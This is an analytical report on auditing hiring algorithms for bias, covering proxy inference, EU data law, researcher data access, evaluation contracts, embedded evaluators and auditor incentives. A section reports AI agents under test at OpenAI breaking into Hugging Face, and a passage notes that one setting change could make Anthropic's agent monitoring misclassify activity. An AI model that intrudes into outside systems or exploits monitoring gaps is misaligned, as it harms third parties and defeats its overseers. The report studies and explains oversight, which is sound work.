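Evaluators who need ethnicity often infer it from a surname and an address. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country's population, 40% of people with an applicant's surname, and 30% of residents in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname alone gives odds of 0.40 to 0.60 that the applicant belongs to the minority. The odds for a resident of the neighbourhood are 0.30 to 0.70, compared with 0.10 to 0.90 nationally, so living there multiplies the surname odds by about 3.9. The result is odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%.

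This calculation assumes that, within each ethnic group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Even if that is true, an evaluator who labels everyone with a probability above 50% as a member of the minority will mislabel 28% of the applicants with this surname and neighbourhood.

Correct probabilities would not solve the problem either. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and neighbourhood, 30 of them belong to the minority, and the model passes 25. The pass rate for minority applicants could be anywhere from 0%, if all 25 are from the majority, to 83%, if all 25 are from the minority. The evaluator can narrow this range only by assuming how the model treats people who share a surname and neighbourhood, which is close to assuming the answer. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier work by Kallus and colleagues that found such proxies unreliable for assessing disparities.

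Errors in assigning people to groups can also exaggerate a bias if they are related to the decision. Suppose that a model mainly penalises distinctive surnames. Of 1,000 minority applicants, it passes 18% of the 800 whose surnames reveal their ethnicity and 33% of the other 200, which is 21% overall. It passes 30% of 1,000 majority applicants. An evaluator who infers ethnicity from surnames counts those 200 as majority applicants and calculates pass rates of 18% for the minority and 30.5% for the majority. This gives an impact ratio of 0.59, but the true ratio is 0.70.

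A better approach is to ask a random sample of applicants to state their ethnicity and use the answers to measure how often the guesses are wrong and for whom. This requires collecting sensitive data, which the law restricts.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and trade union membership. Sex and age are not among them, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, but it restricted the data that companies needed to detect it and had no EU-wide exemption for bias testing.

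The AI Act of 2024 created an exemption for processing sensitive data, but only for providers (roughly, developers) of systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, in force since July 2026. It extends the exemption to deployers and to the developers of other AI systems. A supermarket can now rely on it to check for ethnic bias in a hiring model it bought. Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and to limit its scope clearly, as the National Law Review reported.

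A company that uses the exemption must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The company limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
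- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The finding that synthetic data hide disparities should help companies meet the first of these. The ban on access by other parties is a serious obstacle for an outside evaluator. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considered a software team that shares sensitive data with overseas specialists to build an unbiased recruitment system. It concluded that this would break the rule, which had the same wording in the 2024 Act.

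*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for employers, lists external auditors among the third parties who must not receive the data. But it also asks whether third parties with access have signed confidentiality agreements, which suggests that some may have it. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an auditor who works under contract on the company's premises counts as one. The exemption covers only providers and deployers, so a university or newspaper would need another legal basis, such as the applicants' explicit consent.

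The safest arrangement is probably for the company to keep the sensitive data, run the evaluator's code on them, and return only counts for each group, perhaps with noise added. But the evaluator must then trust the company to run the code on the right records. Because of the duty to delete, a second evaluator who doubts the result may also find that the data no longer exist.

Article 4a also permits the deployers and developers it newly covers to test for bias, but does not require them to. In the United States, employers will have less reason to keep records by group if the EEOC rescinds its guidelines.

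### Half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a research consortium, hosted a very large Facebook dataset about web links shared on the platform. It counted each link's views, clicks and reactions, broken down by characteristics such as age, gender and political leaning. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the US figures left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. By then, researchers had used the data in numerous studies over two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021).

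Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University found the error in the data Facebook gave researchers when he noticed that it did not match Facebook's own published report on its most widely viewed content.

The same data had a different flaw, because Facebook had openly left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had just published a study of that flaw, and in an addendum they worked out how much the error mattered. A separate sample of web users suggested that about 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news. When the team removed the less-shared links from that sample, the figure rose to 7%. Facebook's original dataset gave 10%, and the corrected one also gave 7%.

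The gap Facebook had disclosed therefore distorted the result more than the undisclosed error did. That error had also made Facebook look worse, so it is poor evidence of an attempt to deceive. Allen and colleagues' main finding, that the dataset greatly overstates the share of fake news, still held, although the overstatement fell from about four times to about three.

They could measure the damage because they could compare Facebook's data with a sample from outside the company. An evaluator of a hiring model rarely has such a sample. If the vendor's export accidentally leaves out half the applicants, the evaluator may notice only by checking the totals against the employer's own records.

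### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU has tried to make access to data a right. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits, and its Article 40 gives researchers a right to request data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. These include LinkedIn, and in August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A researcher could therefore ask for data on how LinkedIn shows job advertisements to women and men, but Article 40 gives no right to the records of a firm that sells hiring software to supermarkets.

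*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes to platform data. Researchers who want data that are already public, such as a feed of public posts, apply directly to the platform. Those who want internal data must first get a national regulator to vet them, usually Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, so a journalist with no research post cannot apply. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as discrimination.

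Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since October 2025. In May 2026, a Commission official counted almost 50 requests, none of which had yet produced any data, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said regulators had still not approved any requests. She added that regulators asked several rounds of questions before they would consider approval, and that researchers had to apply separately for each platform.

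Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, and under the European Union's detailed rules, researchers may also request data that the catalogues omit. Weller found the catalogues superficial so far. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, adds that the law never defines "data" and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised data. These sets can be enough to compare two groups' selection rates, but only if the platform has split the data by those groups.

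Money is another barrier. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* notes that funders want to see that a project has data before they give a grant, but researchers need funding to pursue the data. This favours well-funded and established researchers. Nearly a year in, the right to internal data had not helped anyone evaluate a platform for bias. Some delay is normal for a new legal process, and the first approvals may make later ones quicker.

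### Another employer or another year

Data can be complete and accurate but still come from the wrong people. Ajarra and Basu point out that a parity gap depends on both the model and the population it judges. The same model can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at one employer and fall far short of it at another.

Suppose that a model passes 30% of applicants who have worked continuously and 10% of those who have taken a career break. Assume for simplicity that no men have taken a break, so their selection rate is 30%. At an employer that mostly hires recent graduates, 5% of the women have taken a break. Their selection rate is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.29, and the impact ratio is 0.97. At the supermarket, 45% of the women have taken a break. Their selection rate is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.21, and the impact ratio is 0.70. A report based on the graduates would be accurate,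 but it would miss the disparity that women face at the supermarket.

Pooling the records of several employers doesn't solve this. For example, a vendor might have two clients, each with 500 male and 500 female applicants. One client passes 40% of the men and 22% of the women, and the other passes 20% of both. Together they pass 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so the vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.70, even though the ratio is 0.55 at one client and 1.00 at the other.

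Time has the same effect, because a recruitment drive, a change in the job or a recession can alter who applies, and the employer may have changed the cut-off score since the data were collected. The period that a company picks for a joint study can also be unusual. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* uses a study of the 2020 US election, which researchers carried out with Meta, to illustrate how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias the results.

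An evaluator can sometimes adjust old data to fit a new population. Someone who knew the pass rates for graduates with and without a break, and knew that 45% of the supermarket's female applicants had taken one, could have predicted the 21% rate without seeing any of the supermarket's decisions. This works only if the model is the same, the evaluator knows which characteristic matters, and the old data include enough people who have it. If the graduate employer had 1,000 female applicants, only 50 had taken a break. The 95% interval for their pass rate runs from about 2% to 18%, so the predicted impact ratio could range from about 0.58 to 0.82, even if every other figure were exact.

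## Openness to review: who sets the scope, the time and the right to publish

An evaluator who suspects that last year's applicant records are out of date needs the right to ask for newer ones. The terms of the evaluation determine whether the evaluator has that right, and the evaluator and the developer usually settle them in a contract before work begins. A developer that supplies excellent data can still influence the verdict through these terms.

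### The terms of an evaluation

For a hiring model, the contract should answer at least these questions:

- **Who chooses the questions?** The model in the earlier example passed equally qualified women and men at the same rate, but its impact ratio was 0.70. A vendor that permits only a comparison of equally qualified applicants will get a clean report.
- **Which version does the evaluator test?** It should be the one that the supermarket uses, with the supermarket's own cut-off score.
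- **How long does the evaluator have?** A few days may be enough to calculate a ratio, but too short to discover that the log omits some of the applicants.
- **Can the evaluator follow up a surprise?** If women with career breaks rarely pass, finding out why may take records or interviews that nobody planned for.
- **Who may redact the report, and on what grounds?** A right to remove source code is much narrower than a right to remove anything the public does not already know.
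- **Who decides on publication?** The developer may be able to comment on the report, delay it or stop it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a compromise called an exit clause. The developer can block publication of the findings, but the public still learns that a review took place, when, and for what purpose. This may persuade reluctant developers to take part, though it also lets them withhold bad results.

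Blocking publication is a particular problem when a vendor can commission several evaluations. Suppose a model's true impact ratio is 0.70, and five evaluators each test a separate random sample of 200 men and 200 women. Each has about a 22% chance of measuring a ratio of 0.80 or more by chance, so the vendor has a 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%, chance of getting at least one such report. If it can suppress the others without readers learning they exist, readers will see only the favourable one. Under an exit clause, readers would at least know about all five reviews and could ask what happened to the rest.

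### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation and list its restrictions: three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let the company redact any non-public information. The incident was about security, but the same terms could apply to an investigation of bias.

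METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own account, confirms these restrictions. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

The original plan allowed only two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice after the team raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. The team started with about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300 from a much broader search. It could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself, but it could request more, and it spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. The follow-up visits improved the evidence considerably, but they depended on OpenAI's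 willingness to invite the team back.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator of a hiring model could similarly pick 100 confirmation emails at random and look for each application in the log. If all 100 were there, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of applications were missing.

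Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several topics relevant to judging the company, including whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

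The investigators were not allowed to query the main model. According to METR, OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either, which makes the ban look less one-sided. The investigators still could not test how the model would behave under other conditions.

OpenAI's power to redact was as broad as Goyal and colleagues say, except that METR could always give a general description of the scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This statement helps readers, who could not otherwise judge how much the cuts mattered.

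A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. An evaluator who needs to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, whatever the contract says about editorial control. METR made changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

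### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. According to Charnock and colleagues, Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered a review team desks, company laptops, permissions like those of the internal risk assessors, and access with no end date. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too.

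The argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders usually get access too late and see too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which testing the model alone will not reveal. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

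In a March 2026 trial, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure. Hiring software can have similar flaws. An outsider might never suspect that a program drops unreadable CVs before they reach the log, but the vendor's engineers may mention it in a meeting.

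Charnock and colleagues propose the following terms for embedded evaluators:

- They can see whatever comparable employees can see, and the company must give a specific reason if it refuses a further request.
- They work continuously. Where this is not yet possible, they make regular visits, last as long as the work requires, and return after a serious incident.
- They publish a detailed report at least every three months.
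- They can take serious or unresolved concerns to the board.
- The company announces which recommendations it will adopt and later reports on its progress.

A visit of fixed length is easier for the company to plan, but the evaluator may run out of time just as something unexpected comes up. If the company also chooses the dates, it can invite the evaluator when it expects a good result. Unannounced inspections, which food regulators use, would prevent this, but a software company may need time to vet the visitors and set up their access.

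Companies have begun to keep their promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

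Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object to the arrangement itself because they fear that evaluation will depend on the goodwill of a few companies and come to serve mainly the developers' purposes.

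This objection is especially strong for bias. Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model might screen job applicants in one place and draft emails in another, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation. A team at the developer's office could not learn which applicants a supermarket had interviewed by studying the model. It would need to be embedded with the deployer, or at least have the deployer's records.

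### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, said the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One mentioned proposals to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop anyone from being embedded at two companies at once.

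*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to check and approve reports from new firms until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and that reviewers are free to disclose any large cuts.

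The anonymous accounts may be incomplete, but Anthropic's reply confirms that the company can hold back some evaluators' reports. Inexperienced evaluators probably make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct errors of fact and publish a response without having to approve the report.

Evaluators can still publish criticism when a company has a broad right to redact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it also published its view that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

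Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, is narrower. A company could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" needs a careful definition, because a vendor that could lose most of its customers over an impact ratio of 0.70 might claim that the ratio itself is commercially sensitive. A contract would be safer if it listed the protected material, such as source code and training methods, and did not allow redaction based on a finding's commercial effect.

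Even a careful list will not settle every case. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a vendor may regard the penalty its model applies to career breaks as a trade secret, but that penalty may also be the best evidence of why the model rejects women.

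Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence itself should be public, since nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra was one of the August investigators but was writing in a personal capacity about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measures. The calculations for measuring bias are much more settled, but people disagree about which fairness criterion to apply. If a report gives only a verdict, readers who prefer another criterion cannot check the system against it. They could do so with a table showing how many qualified and unqualified people in each group applied and how many passed, which would reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

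### What "appropriate" access means in the EU

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. Appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not spell out what these involve. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January, suggest three access levels to fill the gap:

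| Level | Access to the model | Information | Their reading of the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

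The levels describe what the evaluator gets, whereas the AI Assurance Levels also cover how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. Under the researchers' own interpretation, a company could in some cases satisfy the Code while telling the evaluator very little. They expect the standards to change.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also treat time as part of access. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. A longer period lets evaluators design their own tests, find their mistakes and rerun the tests. It also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may interfere with the release date.

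The three levels combine deeper access to the model with more information about it, which is a drawback for a bias evaluation. Someone comparing selection rates may need little more than the model's decisions, but a lot of information about cut-off scores, versions and missing records. The paper discusses model access, information and time separately before combining them, but a contract for a bias audit would do better to keep them separate.

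The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model independently of the Code. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this either to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act leaves the details, such as how the Commission selects the experts, to implementing rules.

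These powers apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover a small classifier built to screen job applications. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and once its rules for such systems apply, national authorities will be able to demand the documentation and the training and test data. A university or newspaper cannot use any of these powers on its own initiative.

### Evaluators without an invitation

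A newspaper that tests a hiring tool by sending it invented applications has no audit contract with the vendor, so the vendor cannot restrict its questions or redact its article. But the vendor can close the newspaper's accounts or sue it for breaching the terms of service, and the newspaper may also face legal action under anti-hacking law. A small organisation might abandon a sound investigation because it could not afford to defend itself.

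In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours for people who test AI systems in good faith. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, a legal safe harbour would protect testers from legal reprisals and a technical one from losing their accounts. The idea has a precedent in computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it.

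A company's promise not to sue would remove much of the risk, but it binds only that company. Even if a vendor made this promise, the supermarket that received the invented applications could still sue. Someone also has to decide what counts as good faith, and a vendor is a poor judge of that when it faces an embarrassing article.

Legal protection for uninvited testers has been slow to follow. In October 2024, US authorities refused to exempt good-faith research on generative AI from the copyright rules against bypassing digital locks. State legislators have since concentrated on official evaluators. For example, Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations earn recognition as evaluators but does not oblige any developer to accept an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding a safe harbour to embedded evaluators' contracts, which would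 help people who already have the company's permission.

### Which limits a developer can justify

Developers have real reasons for caution. Even ordinary queries can give something away, since Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people used API access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. An evaluator in the office may also overhear things that have nothing to do with the evaluation. Anthropic says that some of what it keeps private could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Most of these concerns have remedies that leave the evaluator free to reach and publish a conclusion:

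| The developer's concern | What can meet it |
|---|---|
| Someone might copy the weights or code | Work on site, on company laptops, with activity logs and no copies taken away |
| Evaluators might take what they learn to a rival | Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before they can join a competitor |
| Details of a flaw might help attackers | Publication after the company has had time to fix it |
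| The review might take too much staff time | An agreed timetable, a standard contract and one employee to coordinate requests |
| The findings might damage the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits | A chance to correct errors and publish a reply |

Other industries use many of these measures. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A ban on evaluators working at two AI companies at once would be harder to sustain, because few organisations are qualified. Having an employee watch the evaluators may protect secrets but could stop other staff from speaking frankly.

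Delayed publication works only if the contract sets a final date, because otherwise the company can postpone the report indefinitely. Delay can also harm the people the system is making decisions about. If 1,000 women apply to the supermarket during the delay and the model continues to pass 21% of them, about 90 fewer will reach an interview than if they had passed at the men's rate of 30%.

Security is rarely a good reason to delay publishing a finding of bias. An attacker cannot exploit the knowledge that a hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.70. Applicants could use the exact scoring rules to tailor their CVs, but the evaluator can usually report the disparity without revealing them.

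Legal exposure is the hardest concern to address. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A vendor might fear that rejected applicants will use a bias report to sue. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the company of any demand for documents and to ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential, but the finding could still harm the company. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept that risk, because an evaluation can provide assurance only if it can also expose wrongdoing.

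## Whether an evaluator chosen or paid by the developer can be independent

A contract can protect an evaluator's right to publish an unfavorable result, but the evaluator may still have reasons to avoid finding one. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again, an unfavorable result can cost the evaluator money.

### How a fee can bend a result

An evaluator can give the developer a better result without lying. Suppose that 100 of the rejected men and 250 of the rejected women in the hiring example left part of the application form blank. The auditor could count these applicants, since the model rejected them, and get the impact ratio of 0.70. Or the auditor could exclude them, arguing that the model never had a complete application to judge. The selection rate is then 300 ÷ 900, or 33.3%, for men and 210 ÷ 750, or 28%, for women, and the ratio is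 0.84. An auditor who hopes for more work from the vendor has a reason to prefer the second method, and may sincerely come to believe it is better.

The developer's choice of auditor can have the same effect even if no auditor cares about the money. If some firms always leave out incomplete applications and others always count them, a developer can ask about methods before signing and hire a firm that leaves them out. The stricter firms will gradually lose business. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, but many top-rated securities were backed by risky mortgages.

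Selling advice to the audited company creates another tie. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. An evaluator may also own shares in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie think this is particularly likely in AI because some evaluators are former employees of AI companies, who usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Others may hope for a job at the company they are evaluating. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and AI companies' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about risk, which rules about money would not change.

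### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from a field experiment on pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

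The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification over an inaccurate report, but in practice there was little checking. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

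The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the ordinary system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
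- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also arranged re-checks at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. In the re-checks, 56% of readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulate matter, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

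The new system reduced the excess from 29 points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the re-checks found 14% there.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. The difference therefore cannot come only from better firms joining the new scheme. Earlier work by Max Bazerman and others had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, however, changing the incentives was enough to make the same firms report more truthfully.

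The plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

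The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned to plants. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy payments, since auditors' pollution readings under the new system jumped when the payments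 began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over time.

### How much of this applies to learning systems

Somebody else can check a pollution reading by measuring again. An impact ratio is even easier to check, because pollution varies from day to day, while the same applicant records and method always give the same ratio. A regulator could therefore ask a second evaluator to recalculate a random fifth of all bias audits. An auditor who distorted five reports would then have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one re-checked. In the EU, though, the company may already have had to delete the records.

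Ethical judgements have no such true value. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether rejected applicants get an adequate explanation, so paying them for accuracy would in practice reward them for agreeing with the re-checker.

The rules also specified the pollutants and limits for the Gujarat auditors to check, so a plant could not ask its auditor to leave out sulphur dioxide. A vendor of hiring software often negotiates the scope of its audit, and paying the evaluator from a central fund would not by itself stop that.

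Plants cleaned up because the regulator was known to cut off their electricity. The experiment suggests that evaluators would describe hiring models more truthfully if they were more independent. It gives less reason to expect that vendors would improve the models if nobody acted on the findings.

### Two audits of hiring software

pymetrics was a startup that screened job applicants by having them play twelve psychological games. Its models looked for applicants who played like an employer's best existing staff. Before putting a model into use, the company tested it on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000, to make sure that every impact ratio was above 0.80. In 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to check that it really did this. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published the result in 2021.

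HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired the consultancy ORCAA at around the same time. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the American think tank, compares the two audits and finds the pymetrics audit much more thorough:

| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | University researchers | A consultancy |
| Evidence | Source code, internal documents, working files for seven client models, and full data for one | Documents about one assessment, plus conversations with staff and outsiders |
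| Payment | A grant to the university | A fee from the client |
| Publication | The auditors could publish any result | HireVue put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement |
| Finding | The company tested its models as it said it did | The assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination |

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 in three instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the "Completion Date", but Wilson and colleagues say they received all the money before delivering their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold it over a bad result. They did not tell the company which tests they would run. They had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it in public, and they kept the final say over what they wrote.

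They also made the arrangement public. Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* provides the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted copy of the final report. It also includes his agreement not to work for a pymetrics competitor, which protected the company's secrets rather than the audit's independence.

The researchers tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the data a client would supply, and failed. They found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the tests, but each model went through a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

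Both sides had agreed that the researchers would not question the four-fifths rule as a criterion, look at combined groups such as Black women, or examine whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. The researchers assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, and the company picked the client files, mostly at random. Four of its employees are co-authors of the published paper, although the researchers say these co-authors did not alter the audit's methods or results.

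In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a study of more than 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics algorithms. The study found "clear racial disparities in applicant outcomes". The 2020 audit could still be correct, because Wilson and colleagues examined the tests that pymetrics ran before a model went into use and did not check what then happened to real applicants. Anyone who took the audit as proof that pymetrics treated applicants equally would have been misled, more likely because of its agreed scope than because of the fee.

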